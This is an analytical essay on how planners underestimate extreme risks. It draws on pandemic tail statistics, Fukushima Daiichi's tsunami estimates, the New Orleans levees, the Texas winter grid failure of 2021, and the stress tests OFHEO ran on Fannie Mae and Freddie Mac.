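
### The case of pandemics

Pandemics may have one of the fattest tails of any hazard. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects estimates for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of all the deaths in the data.

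Their list also contains a good example of the Lucretius problem. By its middle estimates, the plague of Athens killed 88,000 people. The record then rose to 7.5 million with the Antonine plague in the second century, 62.5 million with the plague of Justinian, and 137.5 million with the Black Death. Each new record was at least double the previous one, and the Antonine plague killed about 85 times as many people as the plague of Athens. The figures are very rough (the estimates for Justinian's plague run from 25 to 100 million), but no plausible correction would make the increases small.

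Cirillo and Taleb estimated an exponent *a* of about 0.6. The formula for the average exceedance fails when *a* is 1 or less, because the sum then grows without limit as larger events are included. The true average must be finite, since no disease can kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed the data using the world's population as a ceiling, fitted the tail above 200,000 deaths, and converted the result back. They estimated that epidemics in that tail kill 20.1 million people on average, almost one and a half times the average of 13.9 million in the historical data.

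Historical death tolls are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb re-estimated the exponent on 10,000 copies of the data in which they varied every figure by up to 20%, and on another 10,000 from which they removed up to seven epidemics at random. The exponent stayed below 1, so it is unlikely that one bad figure produced the result. But 72 events is a small sample, and they concede that more data from the tail could raise the exponent above 1.

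*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) showed that a log-normal distribution fits the same data equally well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. The distribution has a long tail but a finite mean. When Corral simulated 72 log-normal epidemics, they passed the same graphical checks that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a power law. He found that a power law was adequate only for the 21 largest epidemics, and that its exponent kept rising as he moved the starting point upwards, as expected if the true distribution were log-normal.

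Corral's criticism of the power law is convincing, but the past average is too low to plan from whether the tail follows his curve or a power law. On his fitted curve, with the world's population as a ceiling, the average epidemic of more than 1,000 deaths would kill over 11 million people. That is more than twice the historical average, and also more than the 7 million that Cirillo and Taleb calculated for epidemics of all sizes.

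Contagion itself is a reason to expect outbreaks to vary greatly in size. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about 1,000-fold in a month, and one that doubles every two and a half days grows about 4,000-fold. Taleb proves more generally that if growth rates follow an exponential distribution, in which extreme values are rare, the resulting death tolls follow a power law. A small error in the growth rate can therefore make a scenario wrong by a large factor.

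### When the years are not alike

All of these calculations assume that future years will resemble past ones, which is not true in a warming climate. In a stable climate, a weather station with 30 years of data should break its heat record on about 12 calendar days a year, since each day has a 1 in 30 chance. *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate* (Wergen and Krug, 2010) found an average of 17 at European stations in 2005 and attributed about five of them to warming. If warming continues at a steady pace, the chance of a new record levels off instead of continuing to shrink as data accumulate, so a scenario based on an old record gives less and less protection.

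The effect varies by hazard. The review *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) puts the increase in heat records at more than 50% after 50 years of warming, but it also describes an earlier search that found no similar trend in daily rainfall. The spread of outcomes may change as well as the average. Krug's *Records in a changing world* examines changes in spread. If the spread widens steadily while the average stays constant, records still become rarer, but more slowly than in a stable series.

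Even when the world stays the same, planners do not know its true parameters. Suppose an analyst believes that losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £10 million, and sets her limit £40 million above the mean. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be £5 million or £15 million, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 60 times what she calculated, because the wider distribution adds far more risk than the narrower one removes. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) extends this to errors in estimating the error, and concludes that planners should treat the future as having a fatter tail than the past.

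Economic data also violate the assumption of independence. Good years tend to follow good years, so ten years of boom contain much less information than ten independent observations would. Banks before 2008 had plenty of data, but most of it came from one unusually calm period.

### Disaster myopia and the Golden Decade

Haldane blamed the mild stress tests of that period partly on *disaster myopia*, the tendency to treat a danger as less likely the longer it goes without happening. People judge the probability of an event by how recently they remember one happening, and once the probability seems low enough, they treat it as zero. Drivers, for example, slow down after passing an accident but speed up again a few miles later. Haldane thought officials were as prone to this as bankers, although he also believed bankers had little incentive to run severe tests.

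A decade without a crisis is only weak evidence of safety. If a severe recession has a 4% chance of starting each year, about two in three decades will pass without one.

Haldane compared British data from 1998 to 2007, which he called the "Golden Decade", with much longer series, some of which began in the 1690s. The standard deviation of GDP growth was more than four times as large in the long series, which began in 1857. For inflation it was about seven times as large, and for earnings growth about twelve times. The monthly standard deviation of share prices, the usual measure of their volatility, was 4.1% in both periods, but the Golden Decade lacked the extremes of the longer series. Judged by that decade alone, the crash of October 1987 would have been a move of 6.5 standard deviations, and the worst month of the South Sea Bubble in 1720 a move of 12.7.

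These differences affected the scenarios that banks had to run. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, required them to simulate a 1-in-25-year stress. As of 2007, the largest annual fall in GDP over the previous 25 years was 1.4%, even though that period included the recession of the early 1990s. In data going back to 1857, the average 1-in-25-year outcome was a fall of 3.8%. British GDP then fell by more than 4% in 2009.

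Modern computing made the problem worse. Banks fed their models daily or even more frequent prices, which gave them thousands of data points and very precise estimates, but all the points came from the same few years. Haldane calculated that someone who used Golden Decade data to price insurance against a fall in British shares would have charged about 45% too little for cover starting at the current price. For cover that paid out only after shares had halved, the shortfall was closer to 90%.

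Older data are the obvious remedy, but they are better evidence of how large a fall is possible than of how likely one is. Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, point out that very old data describe a different economy. Some of Haldane's series begin when the United States was still a group of colonies, and even the rise of information technology may have changed how banks affect one another. The GDP series also includes two world wars and the slump that followed the first. It would be rash to calculate an exact probability for a modern recession from such data, but the long series was a much better guide than the short one to the size of the fall in 2009.

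### Forty-three banking crises

Before 2008, many supervisors based their scenarios on history, either by repeating a past crisis or by applying a shock of several standard deviations. American regulators also relied on past losses when they tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The British test for the International Monetary Fund used shocks of about three standard deviations. More than a third of the countries that Alfaro and Drehmann studied published such tests through the Fund between 2005 and mid-2007, and the overwhelming majority concluded that their banks were robust.

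To test the method, Alfaro and Drehmann applied it to 43 banking crises in 30 countries, beginning in 1974. For each crisis they fitted a model to the country's GDP growth, using only data up to the crisis, as a supervisor would have had to do. The models were deliberately simple, with growth in each quarter depending on growth in the previous one or two quarters and a random shock. Their scenario used the worst shock in the country's own data, from the quarter in which growth fell furthest below the model's forecast. They applied this shock a year before the crisis and compared the resulting drop in growth with the real one.

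| Crises | Number | Scenario milder than the real event |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| 2007–08 | 11 | 100% |
| After high growth | 29 | 83% |
| After low growth | 14 | 36% |

High growth here means an average of more than 2% a year in the three years before the crisis. The contrast with low growth fits disaster myopia, since history-based scenarios did worst after good years, when people are least inclined to question them. But part of the difference may come from how Alfaro and Drehmann measured the drop. They started from the growth rate a year before the crisis, and an economy growing at 4% has further to fall than one growing at 1%.

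The 67% covers only periods in which a crisis occurred, so it is not the chance that a history-based scenario will be too mild in an ordinary year. The 11 crises of 2007–08 were also largely one international event, so they do not amount to 11 separate failures of the method. The 56% for earlier crises is a fairer guide to how the method performs in general, but it still means that the scenario was too mild for more than half of them.

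Alfaro and Drehmann acknowledge that their models left out the damage a banking crisis does to the wider economy, and the further damage this does to the banks. This omission would make the scenarios too mild. The models also left out government rescues, which presumably reduced the real falls. A more elaborate model might do better, but most of those in use at the time had the same gaps.

Better equations may not solve another problem. In 28 of the 43 crises, the statistical relationship between past and present growth broke down around the time of the crisis, usually during it or afterwards. Depositors withdrew their money, banks stopped lending to one another and governments intervened in ways they never had before. Growth in the crisis years no longer followed the same distribution as growth in the earlier data.

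History also limits scenarios because people use it to judge what is plausible. Before August 2007, the gap between the rate banks charged one another for loans and a nearly risk-free rate had stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points. It later exceeded 3 points. Alfaro and Drehmann believe a stress test with a gap of that size "would certainly not have passed the plausibility test" before the crisis.

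## Design limits that lag behind the evidence: tsunamis, hurricanes and winter storms

A bank supervisor can replace last year's scenario with a harsher one with some analysts' time, but raising a sea wall that is too low takes money and often permission as well. At Fukushima Daiichi before 2011, in New Orleans before 2005 and in Texas before 2021, the organisations in charge had evidence for years that their limits were too low.

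An existing limit can be hard to replace with a new estimate. It is often written into a licence or statute and stays in force unless somebody with authority decides to change it. Builders may already have poured concrete to match it. People also tend to demand much better evidence for raising a limit than was required to set it.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) based its first design tsunami for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on a single event. In 1960 a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile sent a tsunami across the Pacific that raised the sea at Onahama port, 50 kilometres south of the future plant, to 3.1 metres above the port's reference level. TEPCO put the plant's seawater pumps on ground at 4 metres and the main buildings of the first four reactors at 10 metres. According to the IAEA, the company chose 10 metres mainly to reduce the cost of supplying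 cooling water from the sea.

The table shows how the estimate changed. All heights are above the same reference level.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height of the sea | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | Original design |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method | 5.7 m | Raised the pumps |
| 2008 | Trial: large earthquake directly offshore | up to 10.2 m at the pumps, 15.7 m on the site | Further study |
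| 2008–09 | Trial: repeat of the earthquake of 869 | up to 9.2 m | Further study |
| 2009 | 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the pumps |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami | 13.1 m at the coast, 15.5 m on the site | |

Using the 2002 method, TEPCO simulated 145 tsunamis, varying details such as the position and angle of the fault. But the engineers' society had supplied a standard list of places where the earthquakes could start, based on where they had started before. The list did not include the deep trench directly off Fukushima, so none of the simulations covered a tsunami that began there.

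The new figure of 5.7 metres was higher than the ground under the pumps. Even so, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then Japan's regulator, did not review the calculation, and the figure in the licence was still 3.1 metres on the day of the accident. According to Japanese accounts from before 2011, the regulator had no authority to change the design basis of a licensed plant.

The trial calculations began with a disagreement among experts. A government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, said a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. It had not specified how the seabed would move, so TEPCO took a model of an 1896 earthquake that had struck more than 100 kilometres to the north and moved it to the sea off Fukushima. In this simulation the water reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, nearly 6 metres above the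 ground there. The other trial used the earthquake of 869, which geologists knew from sand and mud its tsunami had left inland. In that simulation the water rose to about 9 metres above the reference level at the pumps but did not reach the main buildings.

TEPCO took no interim measures in response to either result. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that a spokesman later said the company had run the 2008 trial voluntarily, "by assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". This defence has some substance. In 2007 the Japanese government's own disaster council had considered a large earthquake off Fukushima but left it out because none was on record there. Investigators looking for traces of the 869 tsunami drilled five boreholes near TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. They found deposits in the two northern holes but none in the three southern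 ones, a pattern that did not fully match the model. In 2009 TEPCO and other utilities asked the engineers' society to review the list of wave sources. TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami measures in August 2010, and gave NISA the trial results on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The Carnegie Endowment replied in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that a simulation based on a real earthquake deserved immediate follow-up. Researchers had found evidence that very large tsunamis flooded the region about once every thousand years, and under international guidance nuclear operators were supposed to protect against events as rare as one in ten thousand years. Because warnings are easier to pick out afterwards, the think tank wrote only that the disaster "might" have been predicted with better practice.

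The IAEA further objected that TEPCO had based its design wave on the magnitude 9.5 Chilean earthquake without allowing for a comparable earthquake near Japan. International practice was to look at similar places elsewhere when local records were short, and the Pacific Rim had produced both the Chilean earthquake and one of magnitude 9.2 in Alaska in 1964. The agency also argued that an operator who receives a much higher estimate should take interim precautions while experts continue to study it.

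The argument for precautions is hard to rebut because it holds whichever seismologists were right. The two trials differed on whether water would reach the reactor buildings, but in both the sea rose about 5 metres above the ground under the pumps. Either result was reason to protect a few pumps and generators without waiting for the review.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 struck off north-eastern Japan. Several sets of waves from different parts of the fault reached Fukushima Daiichi at almost the same time and reinforced one another. The waves did not coincide in this way at the Fukushima Daini plant, 12 kilometres to the south, where the tsunami was only 9.1 metres high. TEPCO's 2008 trial calculation had come within 20 centimetres of the flood level on the Daiichi site, but this was partly luck, since it was based on a much weaker earthquake and underestimated the sea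 level at the pumps by about 3 metres.

### Two backups and one flood

A reactor's fuel continues to produce heat after shutdown, so the cooling system still needs electricity. The earthquake destroyed all six power lines into Fukushima Daiichi, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. The tsunami arrived about 45 minutes later. Eleven of the twelve generators in service failed, most of them because they needed cooling water from seawater pumps that the tsunami had destroyed. The water also flooded the batteries of reactors 1 and 2 and much of the equipment for connecting an outside power supply. Even with electricity, the operators would have had no working pumps to carry the reactors' heat to the sea. Over the next three days, the fuel melted in the three reactors that had been running.

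A small calculation shows why so many backups gave so little protection. Suppose a plant has two generators, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

If two systems each have a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. But if the 1% is the chance of a flood that would disable both, the chance of losing both is 1%, a hundred times higher.

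Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a tenth of each generator's 1% chance of failure comes from a shared flood and the rest from separate mechanical faults. The chance of losing both is then about 0.1% from the flood, plus 0.009 × 0.009, or roughly 0.008%, from two unrelated faults. The total is about eleven times the figure for independent generators. A third generator in the same basement would make the unrelated faults almost irrelevant but would not reduce the 0.1% risk from the flood, so the money would be better spent on moving one of the existing generators to a hill.

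If twelve generators failed independently, the chance of losing at least eleven would be about one in 800 billion billion. A probability that small is a sign that the calculation has left out a shared cause, as General Electric's 1969 estimate for its shutdown system did.

The IAEA found the same assumption of independence in assessments of sites with several reactors. In most of them, engineers counted shared equipment as extra backup because they assumed that only one reactor would be in trouble at a time. In March 2011 the earthquake and tsunami affected 14 reactors at four sites, along with the roads that outside help would have used.

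Plants also tolerate shaking beyond their design limits better than flooding. The earthquake exceeded the design values for ground motion at three of Fukushima Daiichi's reactors, apparently without serious damage, because Japanese engineers had built in generous margins. Extra shaking uses up such margins gradually, but water that rises a few centimetres above a doorstep can fill a basement. The agency uses the term *cliff-edge effect* for a sudden, severe failure that occurs when a limit is slightly exceeded.

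Small differences in siting and flood protection mattered at two other plants on the same coast. At Onagawa, 120 kilometres to the north, the operator originally designed for a tsunami of only 2 to 3 metres, based on a survey of historical literature. But it built the main plant on ground at 14.8 metres, and the tsunami there reached 13.8 metres. At Tokai, to the south, the operator built a higher wall around its seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami scenario in 2007. According to the Carnegie Endowment, workers had sealed the pipe openings in only one of the two pump pits when the tsunami came, and water entered the other. The plant lost one of its three diesel generators, but would almost certainly have lost all three without the unfinished upgrade.

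At Fukushima, more than 300,000 people left their homes, and the Carnegie Endowment expected the cleanup to take decades and cost tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator in 2012. The new regulator's standards, in force since July 2013, require a design tsunami larger than any in the historical record and protective measures such as sea walls and watertight doors. They also apply to existing reactors, which removes the legal obstacle that left the Fukushima licence at 3.1 metres. Since June 2025, operators have also needed approval for a plan to manage ageing before a reactor passes 30 years of service, and at least every ten years afterwards. Such a review would not by itself have saved Fukushima Daiichi, because the one NISA carried out before extending reactor 1's licence by ten years in February 2011 covered ageing parts but not the height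 of the sea.

### New Orleans

The US Army Corps of Engineers designed the levees around New Orleans to withstand the *Standard Project Hurricane*, a model storm that combined the most severe weather conditions "considered reasonably characteristic of the region". Congress wrote this standard into law in 1965, after Hurricane Betsy flooded the city. The Corps expected such a storm about once in 200 years, according to The Lens' *New Orleans’ flood protection system*, a local news investigation. The GAO, Congress's auditor, equates it roughly with a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane on today's five-category scale (*Army Corps of Engineers*).

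After Betsy showed that waves could reach higher than expected, the Corps added one to two feet to the planned walls. A Corps official wrote at the time that the law was "broad enough to allow reconsideration of the degree of protection". After 1968, the Corps never again raised the design heights in response to new information about storms.

*Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008) reconstructs the project's 50-year history from its documents. In 1962 the Corps had also defined a Probable Maximum Hurricane, the worst storm it thought possible in the area. Seven years later Hurricane Camille passed close to New Orleans with stronger winds and lower pressure than that. In 1979 the National Weather Service made both model storms more severe, but the Corps kept the old one.

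The land was also sinking. In the early 1980s government surveyors corrected the official heights of their reference points around the city, some of which had dropped by as much as two feet. A wall that engineers believed to be 14 feet above sea level might stand at only 12. In 1985 the Corps decided to keep building from the old heights. The engineers also calculated the walls' heights from local sea level but measured them during construction from a lower national reference level, which left the walls lower still. The Corps knew of this mismatch in general terms by the early 1990s but did not correct it.

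Woolley and Shabman trace these decisions to several pressures. Some officials believed that the 1965 law tied them to the original storm. The estimated cost had grown from $80 million to more than $700 million, and local authorities were struggling to pay their 30% share. The Corps had hoped to finish in the 1970s, but by 2005 it expected to finish in 2015. A higher standard would have increased the cost and delayed the project further.

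The engineers also wanted every section to give the same protection, which was reasonable because a ring of levees protects only as well as its lowest section. But this argument gets stronger with every mile built to the original standard, so on a slow project it can justify keeping that standard almost indefinitely. The official progress figures also looked reassuring. Every year from 1994, the Corps reported one part of the system as 98% complete, measured against the original design heights with the changes made after Betsy.

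By then the Corps recognised that the project no longer gave the protection Congress had authorised. A pilot study in 1993 found that the revised storm would raise the surge by one to two feet on some tracks under one set of assumptions, and hardly at all under another. The local office asked to investigate with a better computer model, then spent from 1995 to 2004 improving the model, which outside reviewers approved in 2004. As at TEPCO, it was reasonable to want a more reliable estimate, but nobody strengthened the defences in the meantime.

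Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. It broke through the flood defences in about 50 places and left more than 1,600 people dead or missing along the Gulf Coast, most of them in Louisiana. Direct flood damage in greater New Orleans was nearly $28 billion.

Mistakes in the design of flood walls, rather than the outdated design hurricane, caused much of the flooding. The Independent Levee Investigation Team, in its *Summary of Engineering Lessons* (2006), compared the force of the storm with the intended strength of the defences in each area. Along the drainage canals in the north of the city, three walls failed even though the water stayed below the level they were supposed to hold. Those breaches supplied most of the water that filled the main part of the city, and caused nearly half of the deaths.

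These were engineering faults, not the result of a mild scenario. In 1989 the Corps had concluded from a field experiment that it could save money by driving the steel sheets beneath such walls less deeply, and it applied the new rule to the canals. If it had planned for a more severe hurricane, it would have designed taller walls, but they could still have failed on the same weak foundations.

On the eastern side, the storm roughly matched the design and in places slightly exceeded it, and both kinds of error contributed. Builders had made long stretches of levee from sand and shell dredged from nearby shipping channels. These stretches washed away once water came over the top, while neighbouring ones of compacted clay survived. Many crests were also one to two feet lower than intended because of the sinking land and the old reference points, so more water came over them. The storm greatly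 exceeded the design only in Plaquemines Parish, a thinly populated strip along the lower Mississippi, where the team thought even well-built levees would have failed.

A later review, the National Research Council's *The IPET Draft Final Report*, cites a similar finding by the Corps's own task force, which attributed four breaches to faulty foundations and the other major breaches to overtopping and erosion. The task force also concluded that the Standard Project Hurricane method was outdated and should no longer be used. The Independent Levee Investigation Team estimated that the system as it stood would have failed in a storm of the kind expected every 30 to 75 years. Most of the gap between that estimate and the 200 years in the Corps's description came from walls that were weaker or lower than the plans required, and little came from the choice of hurricane.

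In 2007, after Katrina, Congress lowered the standard by telling the Corps to build for the 100-year flood, the standard used for federal flood insurance. The Corps spent $14.5 billion on the new system, and engineers who criticise the standard agree that the defences are much better than the old ones. Corps officials told The Lens that they had built the system to more demanding specifications than those of 1965, which were meant for a 200- or 300-year storm. Bob Jacobsen, an engineer who evaluated the system for the local flood authority, estimated that protection against a 500-year storm would require walls one to two feet higher, or three to four feet higher in some places once waves are included.

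### Texas

In Texas the limit was a set of planning assumptions. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, compares expected demand with available power stations before every winter. For the winter of 2020–21 it expected demand to peak at 57,699 megawatts (MW), where 1,000 MW is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Its extreme case assumed a repeat of the weather of 2011, with demand of 67,208 MW and 13,953 MW of generation out of action. From 82,513 MW of capacity, this left

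82,513 − 67,208 − 13,953 = 1,352 MW to spare.

ERCOT also had a separate scenario for very low wind, which removed another 5,279 MW, but it never combined the two. FERC, which regulates American energy markets, and NERC, which writes reliability standards for the grid, later combined them in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) and found a shortage of 3,927 MW. NERC's *Winter Reliability Assessment* of November 2020 had given Texas a comfortable reserve margin of 49.8% and recorded that ERCOT expected "no reliability issues", although it added that extreme conditions might require emergency measures.

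Texas had already had a clear warning in February 2011, when a cold spell froze equipment at power stations and forced ERCOT to cut off customers in rotation. Investigators recommended that new power stations, and modifications to old ones, be designed for the lowest temperature ever recorded nearby. The advice was voluntary, and many owners objected to the cost. When NERC consulted on a cold-weather standard, one respondent suggested that it might be "another 30 years before a winter event of this magnitude takes place". Further cold spells strained the grid in 2014 and 2018, and a much worse one came in 2021.

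On 15 February 2021 the temperature fell to 6°F (−14°C) in Austin. FERC and NERC report that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable in ERCOT's area for more than two days. Demand would have reached an estimated 76,819 MW if no one had lost power. A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and in the early hours it dropped so far that operators had nine minutes to prevent more power stations from disconnecting automatically and perhaps blacking out the whole system. They kept it running by cutting off customers, which reduced demand by up to 20,000 MW at the worst point. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 died. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost to the Texan economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

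ERCOT had underestimated demand by about 9,600 MW and outages by about 20,000 MW. The outage figures are not perfectly comparable, because the 34,000 MW includes wind farms and the assumption of 13,953 MW did not allow for unusually low wind. But even with the low-wind adjustment, ERCOT would have planned for only about 19,200 MW. The larger error was in supply, which again suffered a common-cause failure, here across a whole state. The cold that raised demand for heating also froze power stations, iced wind turbines and stopped gas wells, which left other power stations without fuel. Operators then cut power to some customers to save the grid, but most gas facilities were not on the lists of customers to protect, so some of the cuts reduced the grid's fuel supply.

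As in New Orleans, part of the failure happened within the design limits. Across Texas and the neighbouring states, 81% of the outages from freezing occurred at temperatures above the minimum that owners had stated for their equipment. Some of those stated minimums did not account for wind and freezing rain, which can disable equipment that would have kept working in still, dry air at the same temperature. A harsher forecast from ERCOT would not have corrected those minimums.

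In November 2021, nine months after the blackouts, ERCOT (2021) published its assessment for the next winter. The table compares that assessment's most extreme scenario with the previous year's and with the storm.

| | Extreme case, winter 2020–21 | February 2021 | Most extreme case, winter 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate without cuts) | 72,772 MW |
| Generation unavailable | 13,953 MW | about 34,000 MW | 19,258 MW |
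| Result | 1,352 MW to spare | up to 20,000 MW of cuts | 7,169 MW short |

ERCOT's harsher scenario combined extreme demand, extreme outages and very low wind for the first time, and it produced a shortage large enough to require blackouts even after emergency measures. But demand was still about 4,000 MW lower than in the storm that had just happened, because ERCOT again used the weather of 2011. For outages of coal, gas and nuclear plants, it used the worst hour of the previous three winters but excluded the second half of February 2021 because of the storm's "exceptional impact". The outage estimate therefore left out even the worst event on record, the point at which Taleb criticised planners for stopping.

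It then subtracted 5,133 MW from the outages, assuming that new rules on protecting equipment from cold would prevent two-thirds of the additional failures. The rules were a good reason to expect some improvement, but no severe storm had yet tested them. With the demand and outages of February 2021, the same capacity would have fallen about 26,000 MW short.

Experts disagreed about whether this mattered. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, told S&P Global (2021) that ERCOT had made a "huge mistake". He described the 2011 storm as a one-in-10-year event and the 2021 storm as a one-in-75-year event. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, saw no value in "planning around half of your power plants being offline", since no grid could survive that. Rhodes is probably right that Texas should not build enough spare power stations to cover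 such a loss. But planners can also use a scenario to decide which customers to cut off and in what order, and better decisions of this kind would have kept more gas flowing in February 2021.

American rules have since become stricter. EOP-012-3, the cold-weather standard that FERC approved in September 2025, requires owners to calculate an extreme cold temperature for each generating unit and either show that the unit can run at that temperature or, with some exceptions, draw up a plan to correct the problem. They must repeat the calculation at least every five years, so the limit now reflects newer evidence. It is still milder than the worst cold on record, because the standard sets it at the level that temperatures have fallen below in only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000, or about four hours in an average winter. Most of those hours come in a few severe storms, and during such a storm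 the temperature could stay below the limit for a day or more.

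## From shock to loss: what bank stress test models left out

A bank stress test consists of a scenario, such as a deep recession, and a model that converts the scenario into losses. Even a harsh scenario produces a mild result if the model underestimates losses. Suppose a bank has lent £100 billion in mortgages. If its analysts calculate that 1% of the loans would default in the recession and that the bank would lose a fifth of the money on each, the loss is £200 million. If 5% would actually default and the bank would lose two-fifths of the money on each, the loss is £2 billion. Both calculations assume the same recession, so debating its depth would not reveal the error.

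Before 2008, scenarios that banks considered "severe" typically produced estimated losses of no more than three months' earnings, according to the Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009). Many of the scenarios were mild, but the committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, also criticised the models. Analysts had assumed that statistical relationships from a long calm period would hold in a crisis, but those relationships did not hold.

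### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

The costliest example involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two privately owned American companies that Congress had chartered to buy home loans from lenders. They kept some of the loans and packaged others into securities, promising investors that they would cover any defaults. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages.

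In 1992 Congress created a regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to devise a stress test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten bad years, plus 30% for management and operational failures. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test and applied it from the third quarter of 2002. In 2015 three Federal Reserve economists, Frame, Gerardi and Willen, reconstructed the test's main component in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*.

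Congress had required OFHEO to find the worst credit losses on loans made over at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the American population. OFHEO chose loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, and applied their loss experience to the whole country. The implied loss rate looked severe. Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag (2002), in *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard*, calculated that it was more than five times the national rate in any year since 1980. OFHEO also required the companies to survive both a rise and a fall in interest rates of up to six percentage points.

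OFHEO assumed that house prices would follow the path they had taken in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. Prices there rose 2% over the first ten quarters and then fell 11% from their peak. In the real crash, national prices began falling at once and fell by almost 18%. The delay mattered because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. In OFHEO's scenario, new buyers had two and a half years to pay down their mortgages before their houses lost any value.

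To convert the scenario into defaults, OFHEO's analysts estimated how the chance of default varied with factors such as the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the probability that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. They used loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated the model.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters that it was in force. A separate minimum, set as a simple percentage of assets and guarantees, was stricter. Freddie Mac's minimum ranged from 3% to 4.5% of assets between 2003 and 2007, while the stress test never required as much as 2%. Fannie Mae later corrected its accounts, which showed that it had missed the stricter minimum in 2002 and 2003. The government took control of both companies on 6 September 2008, and the rescue eventually cost the Treasury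 $187.5 billion.

### What an updated model would have shown

Frame and colleagues ran OFHEO's equations with actual house prices and interest rates to separate the model's errors from the scenario's. Even with the right scenario, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, four to five times the forecast.

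Part of the reason was that borrowers' behaviour had changed. In data from before 2000, a borrower with a loan of more than 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one with a loan of less than 60%. By the end of 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default. OFHEO could have detected much of this change by repeating its original calculation on newer loans. When Frame and colleagues repeated it every quarter, using the latest seven years of data, the forecast errors after 2006 fell by about half.

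They also built a third version with more detailed data, including credit scores, whether proof of income was missing, and county unemployment and house prices. Then they ran OFHEO's ten-year test with all three versions. The table shows when the estimated loss first exceeded the legal minimum capital for guarantees, which was 45 cents per $100 of mortgages.

| Model | Minimum exceeded, OFHEO's house prices | Minimum exceeded, real house prices | Loss per $100 in late 2008, OFHEO's house prices |
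|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | $0.51 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier | $1.70 |
| Re-estimated, with more information | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 | $3.70 |

The warning from OFHEO's original model came in the same quarter as the rescue, two years later than it would have come with the best model and actual house prices.

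Nobody in 2006 could have used the actual house prices, because most of the fall had not yet happened. The third model also benefits a little from hindsight, because credit scores and proof of income are obvious things to add after a mortgage crisis, but adding them made little difference. The second model needed only OFHEO's own equations and data that existed at the time, so it is the fairest standard for judging the regulator. It would have given nine months' more warning. The reconstruction covers only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, but these made up about three-quarters of the companies' business.

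OFHEO never updated the model, for two reasons. The law required a test that any outsider could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and any material change would have meant amending the regulation. OFHEO was also a weak agency supervising two politically powerful companies. Publishing the model showed the companies which risks they could take without needing more capital.

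### The loans not yet made

Even the best of the three models would have shown both companies to be safe until 2006. Frame and colleagues found this implausible. Taken literally, it meant the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital.

OFHEO tested only the loans already on the companies' books, as the law required. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, when house prices were near their peak, so a test in 2005 could not have included them.

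The omission of new business was large. According to GAO's *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002), a year's purchases in the 1990s equalled 17% to 51% of everything the companies had held or guaranteed the year before. OFHEO ran its model for the auditors on a group of new mortgages with small deposits. In the scenario with falling interest rates, less than 5% of the original balance remained after ten years, because borrowers had refinanced, repaid or defaulted. Towards the end of the simulated ten years, OFHEO was therefore testing a company with hardly any business.

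The GAO still advised leaving new loans out. To include them, OFHEO would have had to guess what the companies' managers would buy in a crisis and on what terms, and these guesses could have determined the result. Fannie Mae's officials argued that new loans would reduce the capital needed, because the safest borrowers would refinance and stay on the books. The housing department had found the opposite in the early 1990s, when it assumed that managers would not know how long a slump would last and would have to keep buying mortgages throughout.

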